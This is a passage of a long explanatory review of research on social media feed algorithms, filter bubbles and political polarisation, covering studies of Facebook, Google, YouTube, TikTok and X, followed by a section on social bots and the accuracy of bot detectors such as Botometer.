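González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, analysed aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. They measured segregation, meaning how far liberals and conservatives see different news, on a scale from 0 (the same sources) to 1 (entirely separate ones). Segregation was high in the news people could have seen, higher in the news the feed showed them, and highest in the news they engaged with.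 A substantial part of the news on the platform had only conservative readers, with no equivalent among liberals, and it contained most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had marked as false.

Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 paper who had since left Facebook, disputed the finding about ranking. In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to *Science*, he pointed out that ranking increased segregation when González-Bailón and colleagues compared whole websites but made no meaningful difference overall when they compared individual pages. If conservatives read only one columnist on a newspaper's site and liberals read only another, a measure based on websites would put their segregation at 0, and one based on articles would put it at 1. The researchers had themselves warned that website data understate segregation.

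Messing offered a possible explanation for the discrepancy in a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). If Facebook gives a lower ranking to links to sites such as YouTube, which host a wide range of views, the remaining websites will look more partisan even if the individual stories are no more segregated than before.

In a reply printed with Messing's letter, González-Bailón and Lazer argued that the overall average combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news shared by friends and pages, but greatly reduced it in news from Facebook groups, for reasons they could not explain. They also found that ranking enlarged the uniformly conservative part of the audience by every measure they used. The page-level data therefore show neither that ranking made Facebook news more segregated as a whole nor that it was harmless for everyone. Ranking may have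 narrowed the feeds of people who got news mainly from friends and broadened the feeds of those active in groups.

Both papers judged an article or website by who read or shared it. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, used a language model to judge the text itself. A measure based on audiences can show segregation even when everyone has read the same words. This happens when a liberal and a conservative newspaper print the same agency report and each side reads it in its own newspaper.

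One study examined about a million articles that the 100 most visited American news sites published in 2019. About 67% of the variation in political slant was between articles on the same site. On Facebook, the average article read by Republicans differed in slant from the average article read by Democrats by as much as a typical *Washington Times* article differs from a typical *Washington Post* one. This gap was 50% larger than when each article was assigned its outlet's average slant. It was also 2.4 times the gap for news that people reached through search engines.

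Braghieri and colleagues attribute 82% of the gap to what appeared in people's feeds and the rest to what people chose from them. A feed reflects friends and followed pages as well as ranking, so this finding need not contradict the 2015 paper's emphasis on choice. By their rough calculation, feeds that simply mirrored what friends shared would still have 59% of the present gap. The remaining 41% would come from ranking, followed pages and other sources, which the calculation does not separate.

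### Search engines, YouTube and TikTok

Search engines have no friends lists, but people still choose what to search for. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded the results Google showed 276 Americans in 2018 and 459 in 2020. They scored news sites from −1 (only Democrats shared them on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). In 2018, the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.062 for the results they saw, 0.106 for the results they clicked on and 0.206 for all the news sites they visited. The figures for 2020 were 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134.

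People's search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained the small gap in the results. Google does not seem to have put these users in filter bubbles, though people who searched in partisan terms could still get partisan results. The larger gap for all news sites shows what people read, but it doesn't measure choice alone, because some visits may have started from a link in a social media feed.

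*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) also supports this conclusion. It found that visitors who reached news sites through Google were more politically mixed than those who came by other routes.

Early audits of YouTube often followed recommendations from a starting video. This shows where the links lead but gives little evidence of what people watch, because they don't click on whatever comes next. According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, most of these studies also ignored personalisation.

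Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed a better comparison between what people choose to watch and what YouTube recommends. They used the viewing histories of 125 Americans, including 93 who watched a lot of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top suggestion beside the video, another took a random suggestion from the same list, and the third took a random video from the home page.

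The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from beside the video, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. The home page changed more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history.

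This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not pulling far-right viewers further to the right on average. It is weaker evidence that their viewing resulted entirely from their own choices, because the real people had presumably found some of their videos through recommendations. The result also applies only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and said it had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, so it cannot settle the more alarming claims about the older algorithm, which nobody outside the company can recreate.

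TikTok depends less on whom people follow, since its algorithm chooses almost everything in the For You feed. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 tests with simulated accounts over 27 weeks. Partisan accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, while neutral accounts did not. TikTok then showed both Democratic and Republican accounts more videos from their own side than it showed neutral accounts, as expected from the loop.

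But the feeds did not keep narrowing. Political content jumped after the first stage and then declined, although it stayed well above the level for neutral accounts. Partisan accounts did get more one-sided feeds as the election approached, but each test used a new account and lasted only a week, so this trend reflects changes in TikTok or its videos rather than one user's feed narrowing over time. Republican accounts also received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party more than twice as often as Republican accounts saw attacks on theirs (14.2% against 5.8%), which a filter bubble would not explain.

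A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found that personalisation differed between topics. It used 68 simulated accounts, each with an interest in cooking, US politics, vaccination, climate change or the claim that the earth is flat, and a language model to choose which videos they watched, liked and bookmarked. TikTok adapted strongly to an interest in cooking or US politics, but tended to move accounts interested in vaccination or climate change towards neutral videos. When it showed videos on a disputed subject, it generally favoured the account's own side. On US politics, however, feeds drifted towards left-leaning videos, the opposite of the Republican tilt in 2024. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may explain this.

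### Why the studies disagree

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies published up to the end of 2023. Of these, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. These counts don't show whether ranking narrows what people see, because the review includes filter bubbles under "echo chamber", and many of the supporting studies found only that like-minded users cluster together, which can happen without a ranking algorithm.

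Much of the disagreement about echo chambers comes from differences in method. Studies of online networks usually found them, while surveys and studies of people's whole media diet, including television and newspapers, usually did not. A study of reposts would miss that someone who reposts only allies on Twitter may hear the other side on the evening news. Surveys have weaknesses too, since people exaggerate how much news they follow and struggle to remember where they saw it, as *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* points out.

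Researchers also studied Twitter and Facebook far more than other platforms, partly because their data were easier to get. Hartmann and colleagues found that studies of Reddit, where users can customise what they see, reported weaker echo chambers than studies of Facebook. Even within a single platform, the Chinese network Weibo, reposting pushed users apart while commenting brought them closer together.

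Some studies measure the variety of subjects people see instead of the variety of political opinions. *PersonaAct* (2026) tested simulated users on the Chinese video site Bilibili and found that after 800 interactions, the number of categories in their recommendations fell by 20% for one user and 40% for another. Subjects can narrow in this way, with more football and less cooking, without users seeing fewer opposing views. Conversely, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites research showing that broad categories can hide narrowing within them. For example, a feed that mixes sport, music and politics looks varied even if all the politics comes from one party.

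The same data can make a feed look narrow or broad, depending on the baseline. Suppose that 45% of all political articles on a platform come from the side a user opposes. The figure is 20% among articles the user's friends share, 18% in the feed, and 12% among articles the user clicks on. The algorithm narrows the user's view slightly compared with what friends share, but the feed is still broader than what the user clicks on. The feed is much narrower than the platform as a whole, mostly because of what the user's friends share.

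Comparing X's For You feed with a chronological baseline does not isolate the effect of ranking, because the For You feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out. These added posts may be one reason why Milli and colleagues found more tweets from the opposing side in Twitter's algorithmic feed.

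## Whether feeds change political opinions

A platform can make people's feeds narrower or angrier without changing anyone's political opinions. Readers may ignore what they see, already agree with it or react against it. In formal models, a filter bubble can increase or reduce political disagreement, depending on which of these responses is most common.

### How a bubble could raise or lower disagreement

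Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, describe the reaction with one equation. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and a user who reads someone else's opinion updates their own:

new opinion = old opinion + α × w × (other person's opinion − old opinion)

Here α is the persuasiveness of the message, and w is the direction and strength of the reaction. Take two users with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, and let α be 0.25. If w is 1, they attract each other, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, to 0.35 and 0.65. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. If w is −1, they repel each other and end up at 0.05 and 0.95, a gap of 0.9. If a personalised feed never shows them each other's posts, they stay at 0.2 and 0.8. The bubble therefore preserves a disagreement that contact would have reduced if the users attract each other, but stops it from growing if they repel each other.

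A third reaction is reinforcement, in which like-minded people make each other more extreme, as in Sunstein's argument about group polarisation. Two users at 0.7 and 0.8 might move to 0.75 and 0.85. The bubble itself then drives the two sides apart. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) compares models of reinforcement with models of repulsion, drawing on earlier work including a 2015 paper by Mäs and Bischofberger. Personalisation increases polarisation in the reinforcement models but reduces it in the repulsion models, because extreme users meet only people slightly less extreme than themselves, who gradually pull them towards the middle.

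Platform owners have an interest in the second kind. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2017 that showing people an article from the opposite perspective can "deepen polarization by framing other perspectives as foreign". This would be a good argument for leaving personalised feeds alone if most people reacted that way.

People may attract or repel each other, depending on how far apart their opinions are. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache therefore set w = 1 − γ × distance. If γ is 1, the users at 0.2 and 0.8 still attract each other, but weakly, and move to 0.26 and 0.74. If γ is 2, people repel each other once they are more than 0.5 apart, so the same two users move to 0.17 and 0.83.

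One simulation showed each of fifty users posts only from the people closest to them in opinion, and varied how many people that was. With small bubbles, users settled into clusters fairly near each other unless repulsion, where users move away from opinions they disagree with, started at very small disagreements. When each user could read about 80% of the others, the outcome depended much more on repulsion. Everyone came to agree if it was rare, but the population split into two camps at opposite ends of the scale if it was common. A platform that ended personalisation without knowing how its users react to disagreement could get either result.

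Keijzer, Mäs and Flache recruited 199 people in the Netherlands through Facebook advertisements and showed them short arguments about development aid and tax deals for multinationals. Participants generally moved towards the argument's position, by at most about 22% of the distance to it. The estimates implied that people would move away only from positions more than about 80% of the scale from their own, and the evidence for this was weak. The wording also mattered, as right-wing participants tended to move away from arguments that appealed to harm and fairness, values that the left stresses more. A week later, the general shift seemed, if anything, to have grown, but the effect of the wording was no longer clear.

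A second experiment, with 272 people, used posts written by participants in the first. These posts had no clear effect. Opinions changed about as much among people who had read no posts, because people rarely mark exactly the same point on a scale twice.

The researchers ran their simulation 10,000 times with the estimates from the first experiment, and larger bubbles produced less polarisation. This favours Pariser's view over Zuckerberg's. But in this model, bubbles matter only if a single post persuades people, and in the more realistic experiment a single post hardly did.

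### Showing people the other side

Field experiments can test repulsion more directly, by putting opposing views into people's real feeds. Keijzer and Mäs describe two that seem to conflict.

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and other prominent people on the opposite political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account moved slightly to the left, but the shift was too small to rule out chance.

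Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people feel less negative about the opposing party but did not detectably change their political opinions.

The two experiments differ in what they showed people. A partisan politician's posts often attack the reader's own side, while a news outlet's mostly report events, so the politician's posts might plausibly provoke more resistance. The Dutch result about wording fits this explanation, since there too the people who moved away were on the right and had read arguments framed in the other side's terms. But neither experiment varied the source while holding everything else constant, so this remains a guess. Together, the experiments give little support to either the idea that opposing views reliably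 push people away or the hope that people will agree more once they read each other's news.

Both also added something to the feed that most users would not have chosen. A platform is more likely to change the ranking of what is already there.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. The academic leads controlled the analysis and the text of the papers, and Meta could not block publication. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the project invited users to complete five surveys and share their activity on the platforms.

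In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for a randomly chosen group of Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer uvncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But they also saw about 15% more political content there, and about 69% more content from untrustworthy sources.

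The second increase is from a small base. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that untrustworthy sources make up only 2.6% of the average Facebook feed, so a 69% rise would bring them to about 4.4%.

The chronological feed had no significant effect on disagreement over issues, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. People also reported no significant change in political activities such as signing online petitions, going to rallies or voting. Tech Policy Press notes that some of them had moved to other platforms, so the media they saw overall may have changed less than their Facebook or Instagram feed did.

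The other feed experiment left the ranking algorithm on and tested the echo chamber directly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first used Facebook's own estimates of users' politics to measure where posts came from. The median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. These figures include non-political posts such as holiday photos. Political posts and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and the two categories can overlap.

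The researchers randomly chose half of the 23,377 participants and moved posts from like-minded sources as far down their feeds as possible without leaving some people with almost nothing to read.

| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources in between | 25.6% | 35.9% |
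| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat posters of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

This reduced the number of like-minded posts a person saw on a typical day from 143 to 92. People partly compensated by becoming more likely to click on, like or comment on the like-minded posts that remained, and less likely to respond to any given post from the other side.

After the election, Nyhan and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. They found no significant difference on any of them and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or those who had seen the most like-minded content. None of the 272 comparisons was significant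 after they corrected for the number of tests.

A third experiment, which removed reshared posts, also left political attitudes unchanged.

These results are strong evidence on whether a few months of a different feed would change the opinions of people who already used the platform. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not undo any effects of participants' earlier Facebook use, which often went back years. They also note that, for ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction in like-minded content, and that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction calms them. They add that opinions are hard to change during a bitter presidential campaign.

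### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

After the election, while the experiments were still running, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess and colleagues did not account for this change, and show that it systematically reduced misinformation. For part of the study, the comparison group was therefore using a ranked feed with less misinformation than usual.

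*Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original researchers, according to Courthouse News. Anthony Paik, one of the critics, told the outlet that platforms can reduce misinformation by changing their algorithms but may have no financial incentive to do so.

The objection especially weakens the 2023 paper's finding that a chronological feed showed users more content from untrustworthy sources than Facebook's ranking did. Some of that difference may have come from the emergency measures, which Facebook could drop at any time, so the finding may not mean that the ranking normally protects users from such sources.

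The finding about attitudes still holds, but more narrowly, since moving people from the feed of late 2020 to a chronological one did not measurably change their views. Moving them from an ordinary ranked feed might have. The objection is weaker against Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both groups had a ranked feed and the emergency measures presumably applied to both.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

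Both Meta experiments removed something participants were used to. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could also test adding the algorithm, because X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological one. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could switch the algorithm on for some people and off for others. They paid participants to use one setting, so they did not need X's cooperation.

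The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and 4,965 people completed the final survey about seven weeks later. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers compared everyone by assigned feed, including those who ignored the instruction, so the results slightly understate the effect of actually using it.

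Each person's proper comparison is with others who started on the same feed:

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of top priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think the investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
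| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on all three political questions. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions on policy and current events. If views were normally distributed, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political measures. Neither change affected party identification or affective polarisation.

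The algorithm changed people's opinions on current issues but not which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party loyalties may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Those opinions seem to have shifted mostly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

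To find out what the algorithm was promoting, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. Liberal posts were more common in both, but ranking raised their share only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The largest political change was in the sources of posts, with news organisations falling from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one and political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%.

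These findings do not show that anyone at X wanted to move users to the right. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, but also cite research that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, suggests another cause in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). A system built to increase engagement will promote whatever political material is most engaging at the time, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative. On a platform with different users, the same design might push people to the left.

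### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. Suppose a user of the chronological feed switches to For You, which shows her posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes them and follows him. If she later switches back, the algorithm no longer recommends him, but she still sees his posts because she follows him.

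Some of the data support this. Among people who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The researchers also calculated that, after the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed.

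The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Among participants who used the algorithm throughout, fewer than 10% followed any account that the researchers classified as conservative. Unless that classification missed many accounts, most users followed no conservative account whose posts could have sustained their opinions. They may have kept the opinions they had already formed. Someone who has decided that an investigation is unfair can go on thinking so without daily reminders, and seven weeks without the algorithm may be too short for the opinion to fade. Both explanations are forms of hysteresis, but they have different practical consequences. Asking users to review the accounts the algorithm introduced to them could help if those accounts are responsible, but would do little if the opinions persist on their own.

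People who leave a platform lose contact with the accounts they follow as well as with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could be why experiments that paid people to deactivate Facebook did find political effects. In a 2018 experiment, deactivation reduced political polarisation. Keijzer and Mäs interpret that experiment more cautiously, because people who left moved away from their own party's average opinions but held no less extreme views of Trump. In 2020, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump in reported votes, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers set in advance.

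### Which explanations survive

Neither the Meta experiments nor the one on X found an effect on affective polarisation, though experiments that moved hostile posts up or down X's feed did change it. The results differ on opinions about policy and current events, which shifted in only one of the situations tested, when people who had chosen a chronological feed switched to X's algorithm.

A lack of data does not explain why the reverse switch had no effect. Three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, so a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations would almost certainly have been detected. The estimated effect of switching that feed off was 0.017. The Meta experiments were larger still, and Nyhan and colleagues could narrowly rule out an effect as large as the one on X, though they asked different questions.

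The timing of the Meta experiments does not fully explain the findings either. The 2020 election may have made opinions harder to change, and Facebook's emergency measures may have made its ranked feed less harmful than usual. These factors may have contributed to Meta's null results, but they cannot explain why switching off X's algorithm also left political opinions unchanged. That experiment took place in a summer without a presidential election, on a platform to which Facebook's measures did not apply.

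Lasting effects on opinion would explain both results. By 2020 most Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed, so if it had changed their opinions, it had probably done so long before the experiments began. On X, people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers after seven weeks that were close to those of people who had been using it all along. For example, 40.9% of the first group and 41.0% of the second viewed Zelensky negatively. This fits well with the idea that the algorithm changes people's opinions fairly quickly and then keeps them there. It does not prove it, because the two groups differed from the start in age, education and how they used X.

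Those differences also allow a second explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm from people who accept the default. Those who chose it were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X to follow serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. Perhaps the algorithm changes the opinions of this quarter of users and has never had much effect on the rest.

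A third possibility is that the platforms have different effects. X's algorithm increased the amount of political content, while Facebook's reduced it in 2020. Facebook users also saw little politics to begin with, whereas almost half of the posts in the X feeds were political. Switching on Facebook's algorithm for someone who had never used it might therefore do very little, or have effects that a measure of polarisation would miss, such as moving everyone slightly to the right without changing the distance between the parties.

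Adding slanted recommendations may not be enough to change political opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they gave some people balanced recommendations and others one-sided ones. Like the X experiment, this tested the effect of introducing a slanted feed, but the one-sided recommendations had only limited effects on policy opinions. However, the participants used an unfamiliar site briefly, while the X users spent seven weeks on their own accounts and could follow the people they discovered. Both results could be right if feeds change opinions gradually, through repetition or through new accounts to follow.

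An experiment on new users could separate these explanations. A platform would randomly give some new accounts a ranked feed and others a chronological one, then switch half of each group after a few months. Because users would not choose their first feed, differences between the people who prefer each kind could not affect the result. If opinions shifted under the ranked feed and stayed there after the switch, persistence would be the best explanation. If they never shifted, that would suggest X in 2023 was a special case.

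## How automated accounts get in and how they are counted

The feed experiments changed which posts people saw, but software may have written some of those posts. Social bots get onto platforms through features that companies built for ordinary users and developers.

### The choices that let bots in

A social network is worth little without many users, so companies make it free and quick to open an account. Many also allow pseudonyms. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) credit Reddit's pseudonyms with supporting the long discussions that set it apart from Facebook and X. But easy registration also helps someone who wants thousands of accounts. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company tried charging new accounts to post, as Ng and Carley (2025) note in *What is a Social Media Bot?*

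Platforms also rarely check that each person has only one account. People have good reasons to keep several, such as separating work from family, and the staff of a newspaper may share one. But the lack of checks also lets one operator run a *botnet*, a group of bots under common control. In August 2026 X reported a Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, 200 of them had posted against AI data centres, though *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that most got no engagement.

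A *programming interface* (API) lets outside software read and publish posts without using the website. Twitter and Reddit opened theirs to developers, who built phone apps, automatic news feeds and research tools. Reddit's first known bot account appeared within six months of the site's launch in 2005. AutoModerator, Reddit's busiest bot, began as a volunteer's tool for enforcing a community's rules. It has commented more than 600 million times since 2015.

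Twitter's blue check mark used to mean that staff had confirmed the identity of a well-known person or organisation. In late 2022 the company began selling it to subscribers, both to earn money and, Elon Musk argued, to make large numbers of bots too expensive to run. The fee deters operators who need thousands of cheap accounts, but it has much less effect on those who run a few profitable ones. The mark also no longer shows readers that anyone has checked the owner's identity.

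X shares advertising revenue with users whose posts attract an audience, which gives popular writers a reason to stay. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) points out that this inadvertently rewards bot farms too, just as language models have made convincing bots almost free to run. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026).

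### Useful bots, paid people and enthusiasts

Many bots are openly automated. Sun and colleagues sorted 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had recognised as bots into 18 types, including moderators, entertainers and providers of information. Most were helpful. However, the sample leaves out most deceptive bots, because it included only accounts with at least ten votes from users, and covert bots may disappear before they collect that many. Platforms also run declared bots themselves. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes one on Weibo, CommentRobot, which uses a language model to comment on people's posts.

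An account can deceive people without being automated. Governments and companies pay people to post under false names, and one person can run several such accounts by hand. After Germany's 2021 election, journalists found that about a third of the most active commenters on the Facebook pages of the AfD, a radical populist party, were fake or inauthentic. Klinger cites this in *Computational Propaganda and the Future of Democratic Elections* as an example of how easily a party can inflate its apparent support. The finding does not show how many of the accounts were bots.

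Real supporters can also coordinate openly. In a "follow train", political activists follow one another to raise their follower counts quickly. Others post a great deal. In a German campaign against a UN migration agreement in 2018, 0.28% of the accounts posting about it produced more than 20% of the retweets. Detection software can classify such accounts as bots, and some are partly automated. Researchers call an account a *cyborg* if software runs it most of the time and a person takes over when necessary.

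Whether these accounts count as bots depends on the definition. Ng and Carley count any automated account as a bot, whatever its purpose, including a newspaper's automatic headline feed. Other researchers count only accounts that pose as people and try to manipulate opinion. Germany's 2020 media treaty requires labels on automated posts from accounts that appear to belong to people. Klinger doubts that regulators can enforce this, because they cannot tell from outside how automated an account is. She would rather target artificial amplification, whether people or software produce it.

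### What detectors look for

The best-known detector is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University have run since 2014. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, describe an early version that computed 1,150 features of each Twitter account:

- **Account:** its age, its numbers of followers and posts, whether it has a profile picture, and how many digits are in its name.
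- **Network position:** who retweets and mentions whom, and how closely those accounts are connected.
- **Timing:** how often the account posts and how regular the gaps are.
- **Text:** the length and variety of its posts, the kinds of words in them, and the emotions they express.

Botometer learned which combinations were typical of bots from about 15,000 accounts labelled as bots and 16,000 labelled as human. It gave each new account a score from 0 (like a person) to 1 (like a bot). Varol and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two groups with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. Botometer's AUC was 0.95 on accounts from the collection it had learned from.

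The researchers then tested the detector on 3,000 more recent accounts that volunteers had labeled by hand, and its AUC fell to 0.85. Adding these accounts to the training data brought it back to 0.94, so the detector could learn to recognize newer bots once somebody had identified them. But pairs of volunteers agreed on only 75% of the accounts they both examined. A detector trained on such labels also learns the volunteers' mistakes, and testing it against the same kind of labels will not reveal those mistakes.

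Other methods analyze groups of accounts, because an operator can easily change how often one bot posts but has more trouble hiding that many bots work together. In *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018) found that bots interacted with humans more than with other bots, and built a detector on this pattern. Varol and colleagues had found that simple bots tended to retweet each other. Both patterns are plausible, since bots promoting a politician need human readers while bots inflating each other's popularity do not. A detector that relies on one pattern may therefore miss bots that follow the other.

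### Why a good detector can give a bad count

Even an accurate detector can mislead when bots are rare. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector is right about 90% of the bots and 90% of the people:

| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| People | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 140 accounts, and only 45 of them (32%) are bots. Someone who simply counted the flags would report that 14% of the accounts were bots, almost three times the true share. If p is the true share, the apparent share is

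0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p

Even with no bots, the detector would still flag 10% of accounts. Researchers who know both error rates can calculate the true 5% from the reported 14%. But small mistakes about those rates can change the estimate a lot. If the detector actually flagged 14% of people instead of 10%, the same result would be consistent with no bots.

Researchers can reduce false alarms by flagging only accounts with very high scores, but they then miss more bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) measured this trade-off in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They collected Botometer's scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Nearly half were easy cases, either national politicians or bots that mostly said openly what they were. The rest came from the collection that Varol's volunteers had labelled. Rauchfleisch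 and Kaiser calculated that if 15% of a population were bots and researchers used a threshold of 0.76, as one German study had, 41% of the flagged accounts would be human and the detector would miss about 80% of the bots.

In 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots, this means finding about 30 bots and wrongly flagging about 21 people. The estimated share of bots would be about 5% instead of 15%. So a count that includes false alarms can still be too low, and even a correct total may come from a list with many wrongly flagged accounts.

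The errors also varied by country and over time. Botometer separated American politicians from bots well (an AUC of 0.93) but did worse with German politicians (0.77). Over the three months, 27% of the openly declared bots in the researchers' main list scored on both sides of the bot threshold, so a study might count them as bots one day and people the next. Most of the 27 wrongly flagged politicians had hardly been active, and only one had anything resembling automation, a link that copied her Facebook posts to Twitter.

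### The early estimates and their critics

In 2014 Twitter told American regulators that between 5% and 8.5% of its users were bots. The estimate that later papers cite most often is from Varol and colleagues, who found that bots made up 9–15% of active accounts. They used several versions of a bot detector to score 14 million accounts that posted in English and had written at least 90 tweets in three months from October 2015. For each version, they chose the threshold for counting an account as a bot that best matched the labelled accounts. The version trained only on an older set of bots gave 9%, and the one trained only on accounts labelled by volunteers gave up to 15%.

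The range therefore reflects different training data but not all the possible error. When the researchers adjusted for how common each score was among active users, the version trained on the older bots agreed with the volunteers on 86% of accounts. They disagreed on the other 14%, a larger share than the 9% that this version counted as bots. Mistakes in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out, but that is not certain.

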